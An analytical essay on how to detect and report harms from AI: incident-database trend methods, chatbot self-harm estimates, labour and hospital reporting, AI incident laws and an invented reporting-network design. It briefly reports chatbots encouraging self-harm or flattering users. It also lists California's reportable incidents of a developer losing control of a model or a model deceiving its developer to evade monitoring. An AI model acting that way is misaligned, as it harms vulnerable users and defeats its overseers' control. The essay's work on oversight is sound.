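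The researchers ran the test on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, on dates from 22 February to 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. Studies that identified young men as the group most at risk came later. But the researchers already knew which condition to look for, and they had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. A bank that knows who applied for loans, or a hospital that knows which patients' notes the software summarised, could calculate each group's share of the people exposed more exactly. An outside network that monitors a chatbot would need the company to disclose who uses it.

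One advantage of a standing network over both systems is that it also collects answers from contacts with nothing to report. As another invented example, suppose it asks 500 employers, in separate questions, whether they use AI and whether they hired fewer juniors than last year. Of the 200 that use AI, 30 hired fewer (15%), as did 30 of the 300 that don't (10%). The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and no manager had to judge whether AI was the reason. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.4, so chance could explain the difference. With the same percentages, the network would need about 700 employers before the interval excluded a ratio of 1. Firms that adopt AI may also differ in other ways, and hand-picked contacts don't represent all employers, so the result would justify checking payroll records but couldn't replace them.

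### Judgement and agreement in the Beige Book

The Beige Book has no published thresholds. Staff at each Reserve Bank decide which remarks to include, and readers judge how widespread something is mainly by how many Districts mention it. Staff can draw on information that a ratio leaves out, because they can call a contact back to ask what happened and, after years of conversations, may know which contacts always complain.

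Agreement across Districts resembles a check that drug researchers use, which is to repeat an analysis in another country's database. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on nine studies of the FDA's reports, recommends this as one of the clearest ways to tell a drug's effect from a quirk of reporting. Only one of the nine studies had done it.

The check works only if the sources are reasonably independent. Suppose each of the twelve Districts has a 20% chance of hearing a mistaken story about AI in any edition. If they heard such stories independently, five or more would do so in the same edition about 7% of the time. In October 2026 five Districts linked AI to weaker hiring, and if their reports were independent, coincidence would be a fairly unlikely explanation. But the contacts read the same national news, and some of them had probably seen the payroll studies of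 young workers. When a story spreads that way, reports from five Districts may be little stronger evidence than a report from one. A Bank could reduce the problem by first asking contacts how many juniors they hired, and only then mentioning AI.

The Beige Book also leaves out the remarks that staff don't use, so an outsider can't work out what share of stories came to nothing. The European Medicines Agency's 894 closed signals make that calculation possible for medicines. A network on AI could keep the same kind of record from its first round by logging every story it investigates, the reason if it drops the story, and whether the story later turned out to be true.

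## Rising counts: more harm, more use or more coverage

Analysts can also follow one harm over time, which avoids comparing chatbots with warehouse robots but raises a different problem. The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026. AI may have become more harmful in between, but more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about it. Leaving aside events wrongly blamed on AI, the number of reports is roughly a product:

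reports ≈ exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that somebody reports a harm

Suppose hospital software writes 1 million summaries of patients' notes in a year and leaves out 200 recorded allergies. Pharmacists report a tenth of these omissions, so the central office receives 20 reports. The next year the software writes 3 million summaries and the office receives 40 reports. The office can't tell how many allergies the software left out that year unless it knows what share of the omissions pharmacists reported.

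| Reporting in the second year | Chance of a report | Omissions | Omissions per million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 400 | 133 |
| Doubled by publicity | 20% | 200 | 67 |
| Halved as staff get used to the errors | 5% | 800 | 267 |

If reporting hasn't changed, the software makes twice as many omissions as before, but each summary is a third less likely to contain one. If a news story has made pharmacists twice as likely to report omissions, there are no more of them than before. If staff have become half as likely to report them, each summary is a third more likely to contain one. The office receives 40 reports in all three cases, and it can't tell which is true just from knowing that use has tripled.

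Publicity can also multiply the entries for a single event. The OECD's monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a lawsuit months later as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

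### A method for separating use from harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that compares two periods, usually consecutive years:

1. Write the monitoring question, which names a subject (patients), an opportunity for harm (a summary by the software), a risk event (a missing allergy) and a timeframe (a year).
2. Estimate the harm in each period from the best evidence available. An authoritative source such as compulsory crash filings is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then a range from experts.
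3. Estimate the exposure in the same way. The confidence in the result is that of the weaker estimate.
4. Abstain if the experts can't agree or their range is too wide.
5. Otherwise, work out whether harm grew faster than exposure, and assign a category.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
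| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Possibly nothing more |

The hospital example with unchanged reporting is classified as Mitigating, although omissions doubled. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the categories don't show the scale of a harm, and want readers to see the underlying estimates too. An official who saw only the word "Mitigating" could easily think fewer people were being hurt.

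### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study is the one on chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support.

A language model estimated how many instances of harm each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described. The estimated total was two for the two entries from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve from 2025. Two of the 2025 entries produced nearly all of this increase. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither entry records ten thousand separate events, so the total is an unreliable lower bound on the true harm. The procedure also calls for at least three matches in each period before an analyst infers a trend, and 2024 had only two.

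Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from other sources. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. From these figures, ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users who are American, they estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the same share held in every month and for every company's chatbot, there would have been about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

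Finally, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published tests to estimate how often chatbots responded badly. They assumed bad responses in 60% of the conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so they classified the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence.

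To express the uncertainty, they let each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges many times. The final weights were 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws, but the weight for Mitigating is deliberately lower because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend.

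The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed share of bad responses, which the random draws don't address. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by that share, so harm per conversation doesn't depend on the number of users. Its fall from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025 comes entirely from the assumed shares. OpenAI had picked its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true number of harmful conversations could therefore be far lower than 4 million.

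The fall in the share of bad responses is more believable than the estimated share itself. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesired responses about self-harm by 65%. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. If the share of bad responses had only halved from August 2025, the total for the year would be about 5.3 million, and would still have risen less than exposure. But OpenAI produced all of this evidence about its own product and recruited the clinicians.

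Two other assumptions could matter more. The first is that the 0.15% estimate, from October 2025, applies to two whole years, which ignores any change in how readily people confide in chatbots. The second is that the same rate applies to all users. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to apps that play a character, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying those groups separately. The average could improve while teenagers' conversations got worse.

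### Where the method works and where it abstains

Self-driving cars are a better case because American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving damage to property. They used industry figures and Waymo's announcements to estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The weight for Mitigating was 91%, though the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated.

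They abstained in their other three cases, which were AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the scams, the FBI's annual counts showed complaints of investment fraud rising from about 48,000 to 73,000, but nobody knows how many people the scammers tried to deceive, because attackers don't publish their failures. The number of facial recognition searches is also unknown, because local police departments carry out most of them and don't report them systematically.

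### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Abraham and colleagues use the same three-part view of a count, but model their six phases on those that health agencies used during the Covid-19 pandemic, when case numbers were incomplete. Two *endemic* phases fall between rapid expansion and the stage where safeguards keep a harm rare. In both, the harm persists at a fairly steady level, but only one has effective safeguards. The researchers correct the number of incidents, using Google searches to measure media attention where needed, and a statistical procedure then assigns a phase based on the level and recent direction of the adjusted series.

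The procedure was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. The news-based series from the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official collision counts. The two series were in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, although California recorded at least one collision every month.

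The two sources moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars following an accident in which one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise collisions in the official data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based measure of risk rose over the next six months because coverage surged, though the rise was not statistically significant. An official who relied on that measure could have concluded that taking the cars off the road had increased the risk.

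No official figures on deepfakes exist to check against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving less weight to older bookmarks. Their adjusted estimate jumps in March 2022 and stays high until the data end in September 2025. Raw counts surged only in 2023, so the adjustment appears to give about a year's warning.

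But the date of the jump depends on a setting in the software that divides the series into periods. If the setting allows more periods, the series climbs back only to its historical average by the end of 2022, and the jump comes in January 2023. From February to September 2025 the database received 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period, yet the adjusted risk was close to average because the bookmark index had risen so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal. Programmers' bookmarks are also a poor measure of how many pupils can fake a picture of a classmate with an ordinary phone app.

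Since the statistics alone had failed the Californian test, the researchers asked whether an informed reader could do better. From the incident reports, they identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The period of highest risk in the official data falls roughly between the last two dates. This gives some support for having experts read the reports, but the researchers chose the dates themselves and already knew the history. In a fair test, a panel would identify the current phase each month, before anyone knew what came next.

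### Warning or explanation?

Neither paper documents a case in which its method warned of a harm before it was widely known. Mengesha and colleagues say that applying their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms", because the analyst has to name the harm at the start. The chatbot estimate needed OpenAI's 0.15% figure, which the company published on 27 October 2025, six months after the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery.

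The method can miss a reversal within a period, as the paper acknowledges, and its own case includes a large one. Multiplying the paper's inputs for each month gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The annual totals rise from 2.4 million to 4 million, so they don't show the worst month or the recovery.

A run in July 2025 would probably not have given a warning either, even though the monthly number of harmful conversations was then near its peak. An analyst with all these inputs could have compared the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024. The assumed share of bad responses was 60% in both periods, so harm and exposure would have grown at the same rate. The basic table classes that as Mitigating, because exposure is rising and harm per conversation is flat. The version with random draws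 would probably have put most of the weight on Unclassifiable.

The phase model has the opposite weakness, since it can react to very little evidence. It placed self-driving cars in rapid expansion in February 2025 based on about four incidents, while a separate forecast by Abraham and colleagues showed the count falling back towards its average of less than one a month. Confirming that a jump has lasted, as in the deepfake series, takes months of later data.

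Both methods are therefore more useful for investigating a harm than for noticing it. They can stop officials from mistaking growth in use for growth in danger, and the self-driving results suggest this would be a common mistake. A standing network could identify possible harms, which these methods could then help to investigate.

### Who holds the exposure data

California's regulator has some exposure data for self-driving cars because it collects the miles driven in tests. Chatbot companies hold nearly all the exposure data for their products and choose what to release. OpenAI has released more than most. Mengesha and colleagues noted that by May 2026 Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had not published the share of its users who have conversations about suicide.

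OpenAI's October 2025 release also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs are rare enough that small changes in method can shift the estimates a lot, and OpenAI cautions that future figures may not be comparable with these. A second release would therefore show a trend only if OpenAI ran the old method alongside the new one.

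OpenAI's next update on the subject, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, included no new figure for such conversations but put weekly users at more than 900 million. ChatGPT passed one billion active users in July, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Complaints about ChatGPT could therefore have risen by a third between February and December with no change in the risk per user. Growth in use may account for an even larger rise, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use it more often over time.

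The most regular release is *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, a free dataset by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026). The accompanying page, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), describes the share of messages on each topic, at work and outside it, and by users' stated age. It also ranks countries by messages per person. Shares and rankings can stay the same while total use triples, so they can't replace totals, and the page describes no measure of harm. The data also leave out accounts that organisations manage, where most official use by hospitals and schools would be.

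However, a hospital can count its own summaries, and an employer knows how many people it hired. A standing network could ask each member to send such a count with its report, and would then have some exposure data without waiting for the AI companies.

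## Would businesses, hospitals, schools and regulators report, and would anyone act?

A hospital that counts its own summaries must also be willing to share the count. Businesses, hospitals, schools and regulators already report some things to different recipients and for different reasons. These existing channels give a fair idea of what a new network would have to offer its members.

### Businesses

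Businesses risk very little by talking to the Federal Reserve. Taking part is voluntary, the Beige Book doesn't name its sources, and a remark about unfilled junior posts doesn't lead to an inspection or fine. Banks are in a more awkward position because the Fed also supervises many of them.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on 5 November 2025, would make reporting compulsory rather than voluntary. Every quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill because AI had taken over the work. The Department would have 180 days to decide which privately held companies to include.

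The count of unfilled posts, which New York's layoff form lacks, comes close to covering employers who stop hiring juniors. But it includes only posts that somebody held at some point in "the prior quarter". If a junior leaves in February and the manager decides in May not to replace them, the post counts, because somebody held it between January and March. If the manager puts off the decision until July, the post apparently isn't counted, because it has been empty since before April. Many quiet cuts in hiring probably happen in the second way.

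The figures would also come out more slowly than the Beige Book. After the end of each quarter, companies would have 30 days to report and the Department would publish within 60 days. A decision made on 1 April might not become public until 29 August, 150 days later, and one made on 30 June might take 60 days. A remark to a Reserve Bank can appear in the Beige Book nine days after the cut-off for comments.

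It is less certain whether companies would answer truthfully. The Department would publish the data underlying its reports, yet the bill requires confidentiality procedures only for private companies. It also sets no penalty for failing to report. The Department could instead add the questions to an existing survey, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally promises its respondents confidentiality, and the bill doesn't explain how that promise would fit with publishing the data. Each count also depends on the company's opinion that a change was "substantially due to" AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief on six bills from the year to March 2026, questions whether anyone can make such judgements reliably.

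Three members of the House introduced their own version of the bill on 19 June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from Congressman Steven Horsford's office. Neither version had become law when Giella reviewed the subject on 3 December.

One of two less demanding rival bills, the Workforce Transparency Act, which Warner also sponsors, would collect voluntary data on how employers use AI and publish only anonymous totals. The Conference Board, a business membership group, reports in *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* that several leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. The group thinks businesses worry more about the compulsory bills because these focus on lost jobs. The voluntary bill would therefore probably get more answers, but not about job losses, the question that matters for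 the juniors.

The other bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions on AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. At a Senate hearing on it in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said the data on young workers are more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). If Palagashvili is right, the disclosure rule would miss most of the change, though the new survey questions might capture it.

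### Hospitals

American hospitals already have legal protection when they report errors. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts of errors to a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed body that collects reports from its member hospitals, looks for patterns and sends back advice. Lawyers generally can't use those reports in a malpractice suit. Membership is voluntary. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals thought it valuable.

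This protection helps only if staff file reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the same inspector general, compared the harm that reviewers found in Medicare patients' records with what the hospitals' systems had recorded. Staff had reported only 14% of the harm. In most of the other cases, they hadn't thought of the event as something to report. A pharmacist who corrects a missing allergy before anyone gets hurt has even less reason to consider it reportable.

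In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health-care and technology organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. One of its seven elements is blinded reporting of AI safety events, meaning that reports don't identify the hospital or the patient. The guidance has a good chance of reaching hospitals because they listen to their accreditor. Hospitals can report through existing channels, such as patient safety organisations, but they don't have to report at all.

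Before that, in October 2023, President Biden had ordered the health department to work with these organisations on a common way of recording clinical errors caused by AI, and to specify a central repository for them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Without something like that repository, the four pharmacists' reports could easily go to four different organisations, each of which would see one missing allergy. The forms would also have to record the software, its version and how many summaries it had written. The confidentiality that persuades hospitals to report also keeps the accounts from patients and from hospitals in other countries.

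### Schools

Schools have survey panels and tip lines, but no national channel for reporting harm from AI. The research organisation RAND regularly surveys panels of teachers, school leaders and districts, so education already has the hardest part of a standing network, a fixed group of people who have agreed to answer.

Faked sexual images of pupils are a good test of whether such a panel would have helped. In September 2023 newspapers around the world covered a case in Almendralejo, a Spanish town where boys had used an app to make nude images of girls they knew. In the following weeks, a similar case came to light at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. That autumn RAND surveyed its panel of American teachers about AI, and its main published finding was that 18% used AI for teaching. The panel was already running when these cases emerged, but nobody seems to have asked it about faked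 images.

The first national figures took longer. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed about 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2023. About one in ten said they knew of classmates or friends who had used AI to make nude images of other children. Thorn published the results in August 2024. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, reported that 15% of pupils knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past school year.

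Suppose that 5% of schools had dealt with a deepfake case in the autumn term of 2023. A panel of 80 schools would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them, and if the schools had answered in December, the results could have been published by January. Newspapers would still have reported the first case earlier, but the panel could have shown that cases were not confined to a few towns about seven months before Thorn's figures did, if head teachers knew about the cases and were willing to admit it. Teachers in the Center's survey were less likely than pupils to know of deepfakes, so a panel of staff alone would have undercounted cases.

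Early reports don't always lead to prompt action, even when they reach the right people. In November 2023, Pennsylvania's anonymous tip line, Safe2Say Something, received a tip about faked nude images at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school. The state attorney general's office, which runs the line, passed the tip to the school. According to prosecutors, the school's leaders didn't tell the police, who found out only in mid-2024, so the investigation started more than six months after the tip. Prosecutors eventually counted 347 images and videos and about 60 victims.

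### Regulators

Regulators would be unusual members of a network because they mostly learn of harm from others. What they hear about AI depends on three laws, each of which covers much less than its title suggests.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among its aims. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't help it notice incidents sooner.

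It is unclear whether the reporting duty applies yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the text, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, treats it as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed the section that defines "high-risk", so a company could probably argue that it has nothing to report until the later dates.

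The definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, so the allergy that the pharmacist catches would not count. Makers of medical devices report injuries under the older device rules, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Reports about a high-risk chatbot that runs on its developer's own model go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports or publish them.

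California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the few companies that develop the most powerful models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four things:

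- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

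The last of these is unusual because a developer must report it before anyone comes to harm. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in 2027, uses the same definition. Neither state has to publish the individual reports, though California's office will produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

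None of the three laws would produce a report about the employer's unfilled jobs, the allergy a pharmacist spots or the faked image of a pupil. A network could still gain something by asking regulators to share what they do receive. State labour departments, medical boards and consumer agencies could simply provide a quarterly count of complaints that mention AI.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

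On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of it, since the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. An AI network might copy four of the system's features.

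The first is confidentiality. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends in a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone with questions, then mail the strip back as a receipt and remove identifying details from the report.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA won't fine or suspend a pilot for accidentally breaking a rule if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

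The third feature is that the body collecting the reports is separate from the enforcer. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on. The last feature is feedback. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, and sends alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Better evidence that the rules matter comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law made reporting by air traffic controllers compulsory but also confidential and free of punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of aviation safety specialists, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Flying can't have become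 65 times as dangerous, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people who had previously kept quiet. An analyst who looked only at the count could have mistaken it for a sharp rise in danger, which is a good reason to settle a network's rules before the first round and keep them fixed.

It is much harder to tell whether the American system has made flying safer. Accident rates have fallen a long way since 1976, but many other things have changed too. For example, the TWA crash also led the FAA to require airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA cautions that its reports can't show how common a problem is. The immunity probably also skews them towards mistakes that pilots fear being penalised for.

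Not all four features would suit reporting on AI. Immunity is valuable to a pilot who has flown at the wrong height, but the pharmacist has done nothing wrong and the employer has broken no law. Employers are more likely to fear bad publicity, so confidentiality matters more to them. Immunity would matter more to a nurse who approved a faulty summary without reading it.

Employees who report their own company need a different kind of protection. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower laws tend to cover reports of lawbreaking, and that private-sector workers usually have weaker protection than public ones. Such laws would not protect a recruiter who revealed that their firm was quietly halving its graduate intake.

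Giving reporters feedback and keeping the reporting system separate from the enforcer should suit every group. Sidhu and colleagues find that high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also find little research on how to support members of the public who want to report. The Danish result suggests that the rules matter a great deal, but it comes from a small, close-knit profession, and 40,000 recruiters would probably not respond as well.

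### Who would have to act

The organisation that receives a report is often not the one that could act on it. The table shows what would probably happen in five cases.

| Event | Who would hear | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| An employer stops hiring juniors | A Reserve Bank, if it asks | Nothing |
| Software drops an allergy and a pharmacist catches it | The hospital, perhaps a patient safety organisation | The hospital deals with it under its own quality programme |
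| AI in a lift seriously injures somebody in the EU | The maker, then a national authority | The authority takes "appropriate measures" within seven days, once the rules fully apply |
| Somebody posts a faked nude image of an American pupil | The school, and the platform if the victim complains | The platform removes the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| A powerful model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | The developer, then California's Office of Emergency Services | The office reviews the report |

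The duty to remove images comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. It was the only enacted law on a list of selected federal AI legislation that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. But each request concerns one image, and nobody has to look across requests to find the app that made the images.

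Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas notes that the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and that the EU's governments added it in March 2026. The ban took effect more than three years after the Almendralejo case was in the news. Better reporting could have shortened that delay by a few months at most, because lawmakers had known about the problem nearly from the start.

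The problem is more basic for junior hiring, because choosing not to recruit is legal and regulators have nothing to enforce. A Reserve Bank can add a survey question and the Federal Reserve can change interest rates, but neither can create first jobs for trainee lawyers. The people who could respond run training programmes, colleges and employment services, and they don't use the Beige Book to decide what to do.

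Bommasani and colleagues are more hopeful about product harms. They think existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that reports uncover without new powers specific to AI, and that a review of regulators' existing powers would show where gaps remain. That seems right for medical software and consumer fraud, which already have regulators. Congress is still discussing whether to go further. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

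Regulators were able to suspend the RotaShield vaccine quickly partly because they already had access to health records at Kaiser Permanente, staff to analyse them and the authority to change the advice to doctors. A network reporting on AI could prepare in a similar way by naming one body for each group of members. That body would have to reply to a signal within a fixed time, either by starting a measurement or by explaining why it would not.

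### One reporting round, as an illustration

The following design and its numbers are invented to show how the pieces could fit together, and nobody has tested the design.

An office with no power to punish anyone, perhaps inside a statistics agency or a university, recruits 400 members. They are 200 employers (30 of them staffing agencies), 80 hospitals, 80 school districts and 40 regulators. Every three months it asks them five questions:

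1. What has changed in your work over the past year that you didn't expect?
2. How many of the following did you record this quarter, and in the same quarter last year? (Employers count beginners hired, hospitals count medication errors caught in time, districts count sexual images of pupils, and regulators count complaints about automated decisions.)
3. Which AI systems did you use in this work, in which version, and how many people or documents did they handle?
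4. Did anything go wrong, or nearly go wrong, in which AI may have played a part, and what else could explain it?
5. What have you decided to stop, start or leave unfilled in the next six months?

The first question comes before any mention of AI, so that members don't feel obliged to blame it. The second compares the same quarter in two different years, because a slow fall in hiring is hard to see over six or eight weeks.

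Suppose the questions go out on 1 March and 60 of the 80 hospitals reply by the 15th. The office records the other 20 as not having replied and phones them. It removes names from the written answers, and two readers group the answers independently. Four accounts describe an allergy missing from an AI-written summary. Two of these concern the same patient, who had moved between hospitals, so there are three separate cases.

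Before the first round, the office sets a rule that three independent accounts of the same thing in one group trigger a measurement. If each hospital has a 0.5% chance per round of mistakenly reporting the same thing, three or more of the 60 would do so in about 0.3% of rounds. If the chance is 2%, this happens in about 12% of rounds, and there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That rate would be too high for withdrawing a product, but it is tolerable for starting a check that takes a few weeks' work.

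On 29 March the office sends the pattern to the body responsible for hospitals, which has 30 days to reply. The body agrees to a measurement, and six hospitals that use the software compare its summaries with the original records. If the software drops one allergy in every 5,000 summaries, staff who read 600 by hand have an 89% chance of missing the error. But allergies are usually a coded field in the patient's record, so a computer can compare 20,000 summaries, which cuts the chance of missing the error to about 2%.

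Hiring needs a different trigger because 200 employers, even if they all reply, are too few to show a difference between firms that use AI and firms that don't. The earlier example needed about 700. Instead, when three of the 30 staffing agencies report that the same kind of entry-level job is scarcer than a year ago, the office asks a payroll company to count young workers in that occupation, as the Stanford researchers did with ADP's records.

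The office acts on a single case in a school without waiting for a pattern. When a district mentions a faked sexual image, the office calls the same day to ask whether the district has told the police and the pupil's parents. If two unconnected districts report such images, the office surveys pupils anonymously, since they know more about the images than their teachers do.

At the end of April, every member receives a page listing the patterns the office found, what it did about each and which ones it dropped. The four hospitals that reported a missing allergy can see that their accounts led to a check, and the other 56 that replied learn what to look for in their own summaries before the June round.
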